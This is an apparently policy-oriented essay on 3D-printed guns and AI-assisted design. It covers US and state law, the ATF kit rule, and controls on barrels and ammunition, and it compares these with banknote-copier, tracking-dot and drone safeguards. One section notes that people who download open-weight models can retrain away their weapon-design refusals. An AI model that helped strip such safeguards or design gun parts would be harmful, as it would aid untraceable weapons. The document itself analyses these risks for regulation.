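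For now, a person who wants a printed gun has little reason to use an AI-generated design. The popular designs are free, and people have already built and corrected them. An untested AI design would be riskier than one that hundreds of people have tried. In Reason's *3D-Printed Guns Are Getting Good* (2026), a journalist reports building a working handgun in under two hours.

One way to measure what AI adds is to subtract a person's chance of success without it from their chance with it. Suppose, for illustration, that AI advice raises a novice's chance of success with a tested gun file from 60 percent to 70 percent, a gain of 10 percentage points. For an object with no published design, AI might raise the chance from 2 percent to 30 percent, a gain of 28 points, though the user would still usually fail. AI therefore matters more for dangerous objects that nobody has yet designed, tested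 and shared. Companies that make DNA to order already face a version of this problem with AI-designed proteins.

The argument is weaker for help with operating the machine than for design. A novice with a good file can still fail because of poor settings, a badly maintained printer or confusing instructions. Volunteers in online groups now provide much of the help with these problems, and an AI assistant on a home computer could replace some of those volunteers.

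AI's help with adapting existing gun designs could also matter sooner than its help with inventing new ones. Designers already rework guns for countries where standard parts are hard to buy, and Wilson predicts that conversations between users and AI will make new designs appear much faster. If he is right, the first sign will probably be more variations on familiar guns.

### File bans and libraries of known designs

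A ban on sharing gun files covers only files that pass from one person to another. If someone generates a design on their own computer, there is no publisher to sue, no download to trace and no website to take down. Governments could then regulate only the model and the gun files used to train it. A government could order the developer of a specialised model to withdraw it, as the State Department ordered Defense Distributed to take down the Liberator files in 2013, but copies of the model could spread as those files did.

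The federal export rule restricts gun files that are ready for a machine but exempts the same information in a printed book. This distinction made sense when turning a drawing into a design file took a trained person, but AI is also making it less clear. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the five best systems were better at this task than any system was at designing parts from words, although the other eight did it poorly. The best systems are therefore making it easier to turn printed information into a machine-ready file, though a part that scores 85 percent on a benchmark may still not fit.

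The effect on detection depends on how many people use new designs. If a fraction q of gun jobs uses designs that are not in the library, the overall detection rate is:

D = (1 − q) × d₁ + q × d₂

Here d₁ is the detection rate for known designs and d₂ is the rate for new ones. Suppose a detector catches 99 percent of known designs and none of the new ones. It catches 89 percent of gun jobs overall if 10 percent use new designs, and just under 50 percent if half do. Columbia University's detectors look only for known devices, so they would be vulnerable to a shift toward new designs.

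The real figures may be better than that, at least at first. A model trained on existing gun files tends to produce designs that resemble them, as Wilson's gun resembles the Liberator. A part that has to fit factory-made components also cannot vary freely. These similarities could help a shape-matching detector recognize new designs. A regulator could measure how much they help by testing detectors on AI-generated designs in a secure laboratory.

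A firmware lock on the printer works the same whether a person or an AI designed the part. AI could weaken the lock by giving less skilled owners technical help that they would otherwise have to find on forums, but the owners would still have to do any physical work on the machine. AI weakens controls on barrels and ammunition least, because a language model cannot supply either.

### Does the law cover a generated design?

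Legislators wrote most gun-file laws for cases where a person sends a finished file to someone else. Applying those laws to AI raises separate questions about the user, the company that runs the model and the developer who releases it.

The user is the simplest case. Where possessing a gun file is a crime, as in New South Wales and Singapore, the wording seems to cover generated files as well as downloaded ones. New York's 2026 package and New Jersey's newest law also restrict possession. Canada's offence would still require proof that the person meant to make or traffic guns. None of these laws clearly treats having a model that could produce a gun file as having the file itself. Police might find fewer stored designs, but a user's conversations with an online service could show intent better than a downloaded file does.

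Rules about making guns apply regardless of where the design came from, so a person who prints a gun illegally cannot use AI's role in designing it as a defence. Eleven states generally prohibit 3D-printed guns and six more require serial numbers on them, according to Everytown figures in Fortune (2026).

A company that runs a model online could count as distributing a file when it sends one to a user. But California's 2023 law requires the distributor to act knowingly, and a company that handles millions of automated requests may not know that one of them produced a gun part. It would be harder for the company to claim it didn't know if its own monitoring had flagged the request, or if it had advertised the model as a gun designer. California's 2026 law could matter more, because it also covers people who promote or facilitate illegal gun-making, and its civil rule extends to reckless conduct.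 No court seems to have applied either law to an AI company.

Section 230, the federal liability shield for websites, may not protect such a company much. A user supplies the request, but the company's model produces the file, so a court could treat the file as the company's own material. Courts have not settled this question.

New Jersey's law would be harder to apply to a developer who only releases a model's weights. The weights are not a digital model of a gun, and the phrase "may be used to program" a printer would have to be read very broadly to cover them. Covering a model trained specifically on gun files would require less of a stretch than covering a general-purpose one. A legislature that wanted to cover gun-designing models would do better to name them explicitly and define them by their training and marketing, as California partly does for gun-making machines.

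Generated files may also get less protection as speech, because the Third Circuit considers who is communicating through the code and with whom. A designer who publishes a satirical pistol frame can point to an audience, while someone who asks a model for a frame and sends it straight to the printer has none. The user's instructions might express an idea, and a person who later publishes the file could have a stronger claim, but the private print job looks much like the functional use that the court did not treat as protected speech.

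### Safeguards inside hosted models

Developers of hosted models, which run on the developer's own computers, can restrict weapon design at several points. OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 forbids customers from using its services to develop weapons, including conventional ones, and Anthropic has a similar ban. Developers train their models to refuse prohibited requests, and many run separate software that screens requests and answers. They can also review accounts for suspicious patterns, close them and, in serious cases, tell the police.

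These safeguards can use information that a printer lacks, because a conversation often reveals what an object is for. If someone asks for a pistol frame, for example, the purpose is clear and a model can refuse before any file exists. Account monitoring can also connect requests that look harmless individually.

ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 a coalition of state and local prosecutors urged AI companies to do more to prevent people from using their services to plan gun violence. Planning violence overlaps only partly with designing weapons. A threat against a person is usually recognisable from the words, but someone can fully specify a small bracket with two holes without saying what it is for. An AI model that accepted every such request would sometimes help to make a weapon without any sign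 of it in the conversation, but it would be useless to engineers if it refused them all.

Little is known about how well the safeguards work against gun design. Developers' published tests of dangerous abilities focus on biology, chemistry and cyberattacks, and nobody seems to have published a test of how much a model improves a novice's chance of designing a working gun. Such a test would need secure handling and a licensed manufacturer. A safer first step would be to measure how often models refuse three kinds of request: prohibited gun parts, lawful props and toys, and ordinary mechanical parts of similar shape. Developers could publish the refusal rates without publishing any designs.

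A hosted service also protects the public only if its operator wants it to. Wilson built his model to design guns, so he has no reason to train it to refuse.

### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model can write the same policy and train the same refusals, but people who download the weights can run the model on their own computers, where the developer cannot see requests, close an account or withdraw the model. They can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. A licence that forbids weapon design still has legal force, but the developer can enforce it only after learning that someone has broken it.

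The best open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by some months. The practical gap may be smaller for CAD, because results depend so much on the surrounding software. The model in *CADMAGEDDON* scored 0.790 with general-purpose tools and 0.933 with tools made for examining shapes. *Foundation Models for Automatic CAD Generation* (de Curtò, Guillén and de Zarzà, 2026) reports that the four best models each produced a usable shape for 96 of 97 engineering parts, and that compact models could be about as reliable as much larger ones. *VisCAD* (2026), from the Chinese company JD Industrial, describes a specialised 27-billion-parameter model that scored 0.554 on part design, against 0.550 for the strongest general model tested.

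These results concern single parts, and even the strongest models still often fail at the mechanisms that Zhang and colleagues tested. But refusals by the leading companies will not keep the ability to do the simpler work out of private hands for long. Refusals can still affect people who use whichever assistant is already on their phone, much as removing gun files from a popular library does.

### AI as a detector

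AI can also help detect gun parts. Thingiverse uses it to flag uploads, but told Tom's Hardware that a person always makes the final decision to remove a file. Human review is less practical for a home printer, where the owner is waiting for the job to start, than for a file library, where a reviewer can take a few hours.

A second AI model could do some of the reviewer's work. Suppose a fast shape-matching program wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless jobs, and a slower model that examines pictures and measurements clears 99 percent of those. Then 0.001 percent of harmless jobs would remain blocked, or 10 in a million instead of 1,000. The second model would also clear some real gun parts by mistake, so a regulator would need to test the two together. The second model could catch gun parts that the first program missed only if it examined every job.

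The models that can design a working mechanism might eventually recognise one, which could help with designs that are not in any library. However, the system by Zhang and colleagues runs simulations on a complete mechanism whose purpose is specified in advance, while a print job often contains one part of an unknown whole. The software would have to guess the missing parts before it could test anything.

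The largest models are also too big to run on a printer or most home computers, so a manufacturer that wanted to use them would have to send jobs to a server, which would reduce the owner's privacy. A smaller model could check the files on the owner's computer instead. This looks feasible because models of that size already do well at rebuilding shapes, but developers would still have to show that the model can tell a gun part from the many harmless objects that resemble one.

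## Controlling parts, sellers and makers instead of machines

A person who prints a pistol frame still has to buy metal parts and ammunition, and someone who prints dozens of frames usually wants to sell them. Governments can control those purchases and sales without inspecting anyone's print jobs. These controls depend on a part that people cannot make at home, a seller officials can find, or a maker who does something visible.

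### The federal rule on gun kits

Before 2022, the easiest way to make an untraceable gun was to order most of it by post. Sellers argued that they needed no licence because an unfinished frame was not yet a firearm, and they sold the frames without serial numbers or background checks. ATF's 2022 rule rejected this argument. It treats a kit as a firearm if the buyer can readily turn it into a working gun, and it treats an unfinished frame or receiver as a finished one if the buyer can readily complete it. ATF judges "readily" case by case, weighing factors such as time, skill, equipment and whether the buyer can get any missing parts.

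ATF's *Summary of Final Rule 2021R-05F* lists "privately made firearm" among the terms the rule defines. A licensed dealer who takes such a gun into stock must mark it with a serial number. A printed gun can therefore become traceable, but only if its owner brings it to a dealer.

Manufacturers and hobbyists sued before ATF could enforce the rule. They argued that the Gun Control Act did not allow ATF to regulate any kit or unfinished frame, and the lower courts agreed. The Supreme Court reversed the lower courts 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025.

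In the majority opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch tested the claim on one product, Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" pistol kit. The act covers any "weapon" that can fire, is designed to fire or "may readily be converted" to fire. To count as a firearm, the kit had to be a weapon and meet one of those three conditions.

Gorsuch reasoned that words for man-made things often cover unfinished versions when their purpose is obvious. People call an IKEA purchase a table before they assemble it. The act itself counts starter guns as weapons, although they fire only blanks until somebody converts them. Gorsuch also used starter guns to interpret "readily". An earlier court had found that a person without special knowledge could convert one in less than an hour, and the Polymer80 kit took no longer.

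He applied similar reasoning to frames. The act requires a serial number on the "frame or receiver" of every firearm. It counts silencers as firearms, and they have no ordinary frame, so Congress cannot have meant only finished gun frames. ATF had also regulated some unfinished frames for decades, and the challengers conceded that they did not object to this.

The challengers' best argument was that elsewhere in the act, when Congress wanted to regulate collections of parts, as it did for silencers and destructive devices, it mentioned parts explicitly. Gorsuch accepted that the weapons provision is narrower, and ATF acknowledged that it does not cover loose triggers, barrels, stocks or magazines. But a narrower provision can still cover some kits. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, thought a weapon needed a working frame, which the kits lacked. The majority found no such requirement in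 the text.

The decision left the rule's limits unclear. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the challengers had claimed that the rule was inconsistent with the act on its face, so the Court could reject their claim by finding just some products that ATF could lawfully regulate. Gorsuch compared the problem of setting the limits to taking grains from a heap of sand. At some point a kit is so incomplete that nobody would call it a weapon, but he did not say where that point is.

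### Why a frame printed from raw plastic falls outside the rule

The rule applies only once an object is "clearly identifiable as an unfinished component part of a weapon", so it never covers a spool of plastic. Its licensing and serial-number requirements also apply to businesses, not to a person who prints one gun for personal use. According to TechSpot, ATF says such a gun must still be detectable, which in practice means it must contain enough metal to show up in a metal detector.

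The finished frame is still a firearm under federal law. Someone who prints frames to sell as a business needs a licence, and a person with a felony conviction commits a crime by possessing a frame. But when someone prints their own frame, there is no sale, so no dealer can check their record.

A seller could also offer every part except the frame and leave the buyer to print it. Such a kit would probably fall outside the rule today, because the Court's yardstick was less than an hour with everyday tools. The same kit could come under the rule as printers become faster and more common, because ATF's test for "readily" considers what equipment is needed and how easily a buyer can get the missing parts.

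### The rule's status in late 2026

The Supreme Court decided only what the Gun Control Act allows, leaving the constitutional question open. On 17 August 2026, Judge Reed O'Connor of the federal district court in northern Texas held that both provisions violate the Second Amendment and are too vague under the Fifth. According to Josh C's *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era ‘Ghost Gun’ Rule Unconstitutional*, the injunction protects Defense Distributed, the Second Amendment Foundation and its current and future members, and applies to four of the company's products. Defense Distributed can presumably sell those products without following the rule, while a competitor with a nearly identical frame still has to follow it.

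O'Connor objected that ATF weighs eight factors, and can consider others, without saying when a piece of metal or plastic becomes a firearm. His objection is stronger for frames than for kits, because Congress wrote "may readily be converted" into the provision on weapons but not into the one on frames. If the phrase is too vague for a kit, the statute has the same defect.

To defend the rule under the Second Amendment, the government cited colonial laws that required safety tests for barrels and regulated how gunpowder was stored and transported. O'Connor replied that those laws addressed accidents and defective products, while ATF's rule is meant to help police trace guns and keep them from people barred from owning them. *SCOTUS Statutory Ruling Not the Final Word on Biden-Era “Frame or Receiver”* (2026), a commentary from the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm (NRA-ILA), calls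 his ruling a "constitutional roadmap" for future challenges but acknowledges that the ruling does not invalidate the rule nationwide. If higher courts accept that making a gun at home is a protected tradition, state bans on home manufacture could be at risk too.

ATF is also revising the rule. Crump (2026), in *ATF Set to Introduce New Frames and Receivers Rule*, reported that the agency had asked for a 90-day pause in the *VanDerStok* case because a new version was coming. His unnamed sources at ATF said that polymer frames like Polymer80's would stay regulated, while some unfinished metal products would become legal to sell again. *ATF Announces Historic Firearms Regulatory Reform Package Emphasizing Modernization and Burden Reduction* describes a separate proposal to let dealers discard sales records after 20 or 30 years instead of keeping them indefinitely. Police could then be unable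 to trace an old gun even if it has a serial number.

### What happened to ghost guns after the rule

Police sent about 1,600 suspected ghost guns to the federal government for tracing in 2017, more than 19,000 in 2021 and nearly 27,500 in 2023. The number grew about twelvefold in the first four years and by less than half in the next two. The rule took effect in August 2022, so the slowdown fits the claim that it helped. These figures cannot prove it, because guns made before the rule were still in use and the totals partly reflect how many police departments thought a gun with no serial number was worth submitting. The government told the Supreme Court that tracing these guns had been "almost entirely futile".

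According to the Justice Department, recoveries levelled off or fell after the rule in several large cities, including New York, Los Angeles, Philadelphia and Baltimore. Recoveries in California also fell, by 23 percent between 2021 and 2023, but the state tightened its own law on unfinished frames in 2022, so the whole fall cannot be attributed to the federal rule.

Kits were unusually easy to target because so many came from one company, Polymer80. Los Angeles and Baltimore sued it, blaming it for most of the ghost guns their police were finding. Polymer80 settled both cases and had stopped doing business by 2024. No comparable company supplies printed frames.

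Everytown agrees that the federal rule and similar state laws reduced the use of kit guns in crime, but says that makers moved to printing. It gives no figures for that shift. Its best-known statistic comes from a separate count, based on data from about 20 city police departments. Recoveries of printed guns in that count rose about 1,000 percent from 2020 to 2024, from just over 30 to about 325. The increase is real, but the numbers are small, and departments that track printed guns may be the ones that find the most. Some of the rise could also come from officers learning to recognise a printed frame.

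The 325 guns equal a little over 1 percent of the ghost guns that police traced nationally in 2023. The comparison is rough, because 20 cities are only part of the country and the years differ. But even if the national number of printed guns were ten times as high, it would be only about an eighth of the 2023 total. Federal figures cannot show the true share because they do not separate printed guns from kits. In December 2021, the Justice Department's inspector general asked ATF to track printed guns better. According to Everytown, ATF reported in January 2025 that police were "increasingly" finding printed guns in criminal investigations, but that statement does not include a number.

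The rule could have pushed some people to printing and still reduced the number of guns. If K is the number of kit guns it prevented and P is the number of extra guns that people printed because kits were harder to get, then the net reduction is:

R = K − P

If the rule prevented 1,000 kit guns and led people to print 300 others, displacement would be 30 percent, and there would still be 700 fewer guns. To measure both numbers, researchers could compare states that had regulated kits before August 2022 with states where the federal rule was the first restriction. They would need police records that separate kit guns from printed ones in both groups of states, before and after the rule.

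### Barrels and the pistols people convert

Since plastic printers cannot make good barrels, a legislature could regulate the barrel as well as the frame. The European Union's firearms directive already lists barrels, slides, cylinders and bolts as essential components, alongside frames and receivers, and subjects them to much the same controls as whole guns. California passed a law in 2025 that will require most buyers, from July 2027, to get a barrel in person from a licensed dealer after a check that they may legally own a gun.

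A background check on barrel sales might have stopped Eric McGinnis, a Texas man who could not buy a gun from a dealer because he was under a domestic violence protective order. After failing a background check, he bought a barrel and other unregulated parts, then made the regulated part with a 3D printer. A check when he bought the barrel would have used the same records that had already kept him from buying a gun.

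Barrel checks would put some burden on ordinary owners, who replace worn barrels and buy different ones for sport. The checks would not affect barrels people already have. Europe's experience also suggests that some makers would design around the restriction, since the hybrid designs became popular where gun parts were hard to buy. Hybrids usually take more work than attaching a factory barrel to a printed frame, so the restriction can still discourage less committed makers. It would become much less useful if home milling machines became as cheap and automatic as plastic printers.

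A conversion device only works on a suitable gun, so a government can also regulate the gun. From July 2026, another California law from 2025 bars dealers from selling certain semi-automatic pistols that are easy to convert with such a device. This approach does not depend on finding the printer or the file. But it leaves millions of older pistols in circulation, much as a printer law does not affect the printers people already own.

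### Ammunition

Every printed gun needs ammunition, even fully plastic ones. Hobbyists can assemble cartridges at home, but they buy the primers and propellant, which no home printer can make. Federal law bars several groups, including people with felony convictions, from possessing ammunition, but it does not require background checks on buyers. The 1968 act required dealers to record many ammunition sales, but Congress dropped most of that requirement in 1986.

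California has checked ammunition buyers since July 2019. In the first half of 2023, according to figures in a federal lawsuit over the law, the system rejected about 11 percent of buyers, mostly because of missing or mismatched records. It identified only 141 people barred from having guns, so it wrongly delayed many purchases for each person it stopped. The figures don't include barred people who didn't try to buy because they expected a check, and nobody knows how many there were. In July 2025 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit held the law unconstitutional, but the court later agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel.

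Ammunition checks cover the widest range of printed guns, but one purchase can last a long time. A person planning a single attack may need only a few rounds, which a friend could supply. Everytown describes the arrest of Thomas Develin, a former Ohio National Guard member who made and sold printed guns and had nearly 1,000 rounds at home. A new check would come too late for someone with that much ammunition unless police also looked for existing stocks.

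Possession laws can still help after an arrest. McGinnis was convicted of having ammunition while under the protective order and of possessing an unregistered short-barrelled rifle. Neither charge required a jury to decide whether printing part of the gun was illegal.

Prosecutors may bring the registration charge less often in future. Williams (2026), in *Justice Department eases federal registration requirements for silencers, short-barreled rifles*, reported in October that the Justice Department would stop broadly enforcing registration of silencers, short-barrelled rifles and shotguns, and certain other guns. The Gun Control Act still treats a silencer as a firearm, so a business that makes or sells silencers needs a licence. But the change shows that a control that depends on federal prosecutors can weaken quickly without any action by Congress.

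### Machines sold for making guns

California restricts milling machines and 3D printers whose sole or primary function is making guns. Generally, only licensed manufacturers may buy or possess one. The law presumes a machine is in this category if its seller advertises it for gun-making, even if the seller also calls it general-purpose. The seller can try to prove otherwise.

This rule puts little burden on ordinary makers. A school can buy a mill marketed for engraving, while a company that offers the same type of mill with gun-making software and accessories can sell it only to licensed customers. The rule also helps keep novices away from the most convenient products, since a machine is easier to use for a job when it comes with instructions for it.

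But a seller can change the advertising without changing the machine. In 2024, San Diego County sued Defense Distributed and related companies over a small mill called the Coast Runner, alleging that it was essentially a renamed Ghost Gunner, a mill that Defense Distributed had openly sold for making guns. A court can examine the machine's design, its customers and the company's private messages. It would have much less evidence against a company that sells an ordinary printer and has never mentioned guns. Buyers can find gun-making advice elsewhere, and an AI assistant could supply it for a machine that its manufacturer never intended for making guns.

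In 2022, Defense Distributed challenged California's restriction on mills. A federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued, reasoning that the Second Amendment's text does not mention making guns. O'Connor took the opposite approach to home manufacture in his Texas ruling, so an appeals court will probably have to settle the issue.

### Background checks on printer buyers

In 2023, New York Assembly member Jenifer Rajkumar proposed background checks for people buying 3D printers, and she reintroduced the bill in 2025. It would cover any printer that can make a gun or gun component, and the state would have 15 business days to check the buyer's criminal history. Anyone whose record would disqualify them from a gun licence could not buy such a printer.

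Everytown notes that the national background-check system has blocked more than 5 million gun sales, so people barred from having guns do sometimes try to buy from a dealer who will check them. A check on printer buyers would presumably also stop some of them, but it would be a poor way to find people who intend to make guns, because so few printer buyers have that intention. If every printer that China exported to the United States in 2025 had required a background check and 1 percent of buyers had failed, sellers would have refused about 19,500 people, nearly all of whom probably wanted the machine for something else.

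The check would also miss several of the makers who worry legislators most. A teenager can use a printer that a parent bought, and an adult with no criminal record can pass the check before deciding to make guns for sale. Buyers could also avoid the check by getting a used printer from a private seller, unless private sellers have to run checks too.

A state could instead record who bought each printer without refusing anyone. Buyers would lose some privacy, but a person with an old conviction could still buy a household tool. The record would help an investigation only if police could connect a seized gun to a particular machine.

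### How police find people who make guns

Some states allow people to print guns but treat the maker much like a buyer. In July 2025, Everytown listed five such states: Connecticut, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts and Vermont. They require serial numbers on home-made frames, and in many cases the owner must pass a background check or hold a state gun licence. Hobbyists can keep making guns under these rules, but someone who intends to commit a crime can ignore them and not register the gun.

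Police usually discover makers through something other than the printing. Officers near Dallas found McGinnis in 2017 after they heard shots in a wooded area. He had the rifle and a list of members of Congress with him. Neither the parts he bought nor the printing had alerted anyone.

In Utica, New York, a 14-year-old allegedly fired a printed gun and hit a house and a car. The shooting led police to search a nearby home, where they found the 16-year-old who was running a printed-gun business. The Illinois investigation also began with evidence found outside the home, an intercepted parcel of suspected silencers, and led to the workshop inside.

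Gun sellers have to communicate with buyers, which leaves evidence. Develin wrote that once his printer was fixed he would start "cranking out lowers", meaning receivers, to recover his losses. He also posted violent and antisemitic statements while working as a security guard at Jewish institutions. Police recovered 26 guns from his home, several of them printed, and a court sentenced him to nearly six years in prison for making and selling guns.

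Makers are less visible than these cases suggest, because a person who prints one pistol, tells nobody and never fires it will not appear in a police report. Sellers are still the better target, because each can arm several people who would not make a gun themselves.

AI could make some buyers and makers harder to notice. People who now ask for help in online groups leave messages that investigators can find, but a model running on a home computer can answer the same questions privately. The sale would remain visible, because the maker still has to find a customer, take payment and hand over the gun.

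### Sellers of conversion devices

Prosecutors have a simpler case with conversion devices than with barrels. The federal definition of a machine gun includes "any part designed and intended solely and exclusively" for converting another weapon, according to AmmoLand's *ATF Revised Machine Gun Definition Does Not Go Far Enough* (2026). The device therefore counts as a machine gun by itself. An ordinary barrel is lawful on its own, so police must usually prove something else about the gun or its owner.

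The legal definition also makes it hard for a seller to evade the law by mislabeling a device. Timothy John Watson sold printed devices online as "portable wall hangers". According to Everytown, police arrested him with more than 900 of them. One customer, Steven Carrillo, converted a rifle and used it to ambush two federal security officers in California in 2020, killing one. In Colorado, investigators recovered 299 printed devices for pistols from two men who allegedly shipped them around the country from one man's bedroom.

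Recoveries of conversion devices rose despite the ban, from 658 in 2019 to 5,816 in 2023, according to ATF data. Many of the devices come from factories abroad instead of home printers. In September 2024, federal authorities seized more than 350 web domains that they linked to imports of conversion devices and silencers from China. Closing those sites makes importing harder, but people can still print a small plastic version at home. The rise in recoveries began from a low base and partly reflects greater police attention, so prosecutions may still deter some people.

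Someone who wants only one conversion device doesn't need to sell or ship anything. The devices are small and take less printing time and material than a pistol frame, so one maker can produce hundreds before police find out. The case for blocking technology is therefore stronger for conversion devices than for most gun parts, especially since shape-matching software already recognises altered copies of the known designs.

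### Matching a printed object to its printer

Printers leave slight marks on the objects they make. Motors, belts and nozzles differ a little even between machines of the same model, which affects the texture of each layer. TechSpot mentions research on whether such toolmarks could help trace printed guns. If the marks were distinctive enough, an examiner could print test objects on a suspect's machine and compare them with a gun from a crime scene.

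*PrinTracker*, a 2018 study from the University at Buffalo, tested whether door keys could be traced to the printers that made them, using 14 printers. The researchers scanned each key on an ordinary document scanner, and their software compared fine patterns in the surface. It identified the right printer 99.8 percent of the time. When the researchers damaged the keys, accuracy fell to 92 percent. Results stayed the same when they repeated the main test after ten more months of printer use.

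Engineers at the University of Illinois reported similar work in 2025, using photographs of 9,192 parts from 21 machines. Their AI model identified which machine made a part with 98 percent accuracy, using about a square millimetre of its surface. They designed the method for manufacturers that want to check where a supplier made its parts, and the parts in the study came from professional production, not home workshops.

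In both tests, the software chose from a known group of machines. Police examiners face a harder problem, because the printer they are looking for may not be in the group. Software that always picks the closest match would then identify the wrong printer. A useful forensic test should include printers outside the known group and measure how often the software correctly gives no match.

Even a low false-match rate would make a national search impractical. Suppose the software compared a seized frame with samples from 2 million printers and wrongly matched 0.2 percent of them. It would produce about 4,000 false matches. The same test is much more useful if police already have one suspect. Let O be the odds that the suspect's printer made the frame, judged from the other evidence. After a match, the odds become:

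O′ = O × (true-match rate / false-match rate)

With a true-match rate of 99.8 percent and a false-match rate of 0.2 percent, a match multiplies the odds that police have the right person by 499. If other evidence had made those odds even, a match would raise them to 499 to 1. If the suspect were one of 2 million equally likely owners, the odds after a match would still be about 4,000 to 1 against. The method can therefore support a case against someone police have already found, but the Buffalo error rate is far too high for police to identify a suspect by searching a database.

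The marks a printer leaves could also change when its owner replaces a worn part during ordinary use. But the most common printed gun combines a printed frame with a factory-made metal barrel and slide, which mark bullets and cartridge cases as they would in any other gun. Examiners can use those marks to connect several shootings even though the gun has no serial number, but they need other evidence to identify the gun's owner.

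### What each control needs

| Control | What has to be true | Gun with a printed frame | Hybrid gun | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal kit rule | Buyers depend on sellers of kits or unfinished frames | Not covered if the maker starts with raw plastic | Not covered if it needs no kit | Cheap printers |
| Barrel checks | Home machines cannot make a good barrel | Covered when the maker buys a barrel | Often not covered | Better home milling machines and existing barrels |
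| Ammunition checks | Makers have to buy cartridges or their components | Covered | Covered | Existing stocks and purchases by friends |
| Limits on gun-making machines | The seller promotes that use | Covered only if such a machine made it | Covered only if such a machine made it | Neutral advertising and advice from elsewhere |
| Checks on printer buyers | The buyer is barred and needs a new machine | Covered for those buyers | Covered for those buyers | Existing and shared printers |
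| Prosecution of sellers | The seller has to reach customers | Covered if police find the sale | Covered if police find the sale | Private sales and more people making their own |
| Prosecution of makers | Something draws police to the maker | Covered after discovery | Covered after discovery | Private help from AI and makers who do not sell |

Controls on scarce parts are best suited to a home where software supplies the skill, because a better design cannot produce propellant. They also burden millions of lawful gun owners, and California's rejected ammunition purchases suggest that this burden can be large compared with the number of barred buyers caught. Controls on sellers cost less to run and worked well against kits, but they lose much of their effect if customers start making what they used to buy.

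Guns also suit this approach because they use standard ammunition and, in most designs, precise metal parts that few people can make. A dangerous object made only from ordinary plastic or common hardware would have no equivalent part to regulate. If its maker worked alone and had no customers, police would have little chance of intervening until somebody noticed the object or its use.

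## Safeguards built into copiers, drones and DNA synthesisers

When a dangerous object needs no scarce part and its maker has no customers, the machine that makes it may be the last place where anyone can intervene. Manufacturers have already built safeguards into three other kinds of machine. Colour copiers block the copying of banknotes, drones used to keep out of airport airspace automatically, and some laboratory machines block the making of dangerous DNA. Central banks began work on the copier safeguard in the early 1990s and still maintain it. The world's largest drone maker withdrew its American flight blocks in 2025, and the US government did not settle its current rules for DNA machines until November 2026.

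### How copiers recognise banknotes

By the early 1990s, colour copiers and scanners had become good enough to worry central banks. The central banks of the G10, a group of large industrial economies, set up a study group to look for solutions. Its successor, the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, has 36 central banks and note-printing authorities as members, according to its web page *About CBCDG*. The group also says that in May 2000 the G10 governors authorised a system to deter people from counterfeiting notes with personal computers.

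As Currency News describes it, the system relies on a digital watermark from the American company Digimarc. It works roughly like this:

1. The central bank hides the watermark in the note's artwork, where people do not notice it.
2. A scanner, copier or image program looks for the watermark in whatever the user is trying to reproduce.
3. If it finds the watermark, it stops the job and alerts the user.

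The Federal Reserve asked the imaging industry for help, and the central banks gave companies the banknote-detection code for free, according to Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004). The code came as a sealed component that companies could not inspect. Adobe built it into Photoshop CS in October 2003, which stopped the program from opening images of protected notes. The Federal Reserve, citing confidentiality agreements, would not say how many companies had installed the code.

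Manufacturers adopted the system voluntarily, according to the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group's *Banknotes & Counterfeit Deterrence*. They had little reason to refuse, because the code was free and few people buy scanners to copy money. Central banks benefit most from the safeguard and pay for much of it. Their current agreement for the watermark runs to the end of 2029, when the system will be about 25 years old. Nobody has offered 3D printer manufacturers a comparable deal on gun detection.

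There is little evidence that the system reduces counterfeiting. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group says that counterfeiting remains low overall, but it does not estimate how much of that is due to the detection software. Holograms, special paper and the decline of cash also affect the number of fake notes. A fair test would compare similar countries with and without the safeguard, which is hard to arrange because the same scanners and software are sold everywhere. People who see the warning and give up are also hard to count, because they commit no crime that police would record.

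The system has caused little trouble for ordinary users. The central banks say that it cannot track computer use and that independent testing found no effect on privacy. Some artists and graphic designers complained that it would interfere with lawful pictures of money. The detector can recognise a banknote but cannot determine why someone is copying it, so it may block a designer's lawful collage, just as a gun detector may block a licensed manufacturer's gun frame.

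### Tracking dots

Many colour laser printers also print a pattern of tiny yellow dots on every page. The dots are almost invisible in ordinary light and encode the machine's serial number and often the date and time. Manufacturers introduced them to ease governments' fears about counterfeiting and did not tell most of their customers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation decoded one manufacturer's pattern in 2005. No American law seems to require the dots.

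The best-known example of printer tracking dots involved a leak rather than counterfeit money. In 2017 a news site published scans of a secret report that Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), had leaked. Outside observers read the dots on the scans and worked out when she had printed the report. But the FBI's account of how it found her relied on the NSA's records of who had printed it, so investigators do not appear to have needed the dots.

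A similar trace on 3D-printed objects would avoid the hardest part of gun detection, recognising a gun, because the printer would mark everything it made, including designs that nobody has catalogued. A deliberate code could identify one machine, whereas a nationwide search using the accidental toolmarks in the University at Buffalo study would produce thousands of false matches. But the code would have to survive ordinary sanding and painting, police would need a record of who owned each printer, and owners would have to be unable to replace the firmware.

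Marking everything a machine makes would harm privacy more than having it refuse to make certain objects. Copiers print tracking dots on political leaflets and private letters as well as on forged notes, and a mark meant for guns would also appear on every toy and medical aid.

### Why money is easier to recognise

A central bank designs both the note and the mark that gives it away, so it can choose a pattern that almost never occurs by chance. Suppose, for illustration, that a watermark has k independent features, each of which an unrelated image matches half the time. The chance that an unrelated image matches all of them is:

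P = 2⁻ᵏ

With 30 features, that is about one in a billion. Real detectors have to tolerate dirt, creases and poor scans, so their error rate will be higher. They still have a much easier task than a gun detector, which has to tell a barrel from a plumbing part by shape alone, even though nobody designed the shapes to be distinguishable.

A counterfeiter also has little freedom to change the design, because a fake note has to convince a shopkeeper. A gun part only has to fit and work, so it need not look like any earlier one. Central banks issue new notes only every few years and know about each one in advance, while gun designers publish whenever they like and have no reason to put an identifying mark in their files.

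The number of companies also matters, but less than it might seem, because a few firms dominate both copiers and home 3D printing, yet only copiers have a mark to detect.

### Drones that refused to enter airport airspace

The Chinese company DJI introduced a flight limit called geofencing in 2013, when consumer drones were new and few countries had detailed rules for them. According to Fortune (2015), the drone compared its GPS position with a map of no-fly zones. The app warned the pilot near a restricted area, and the drone would not fly into it.

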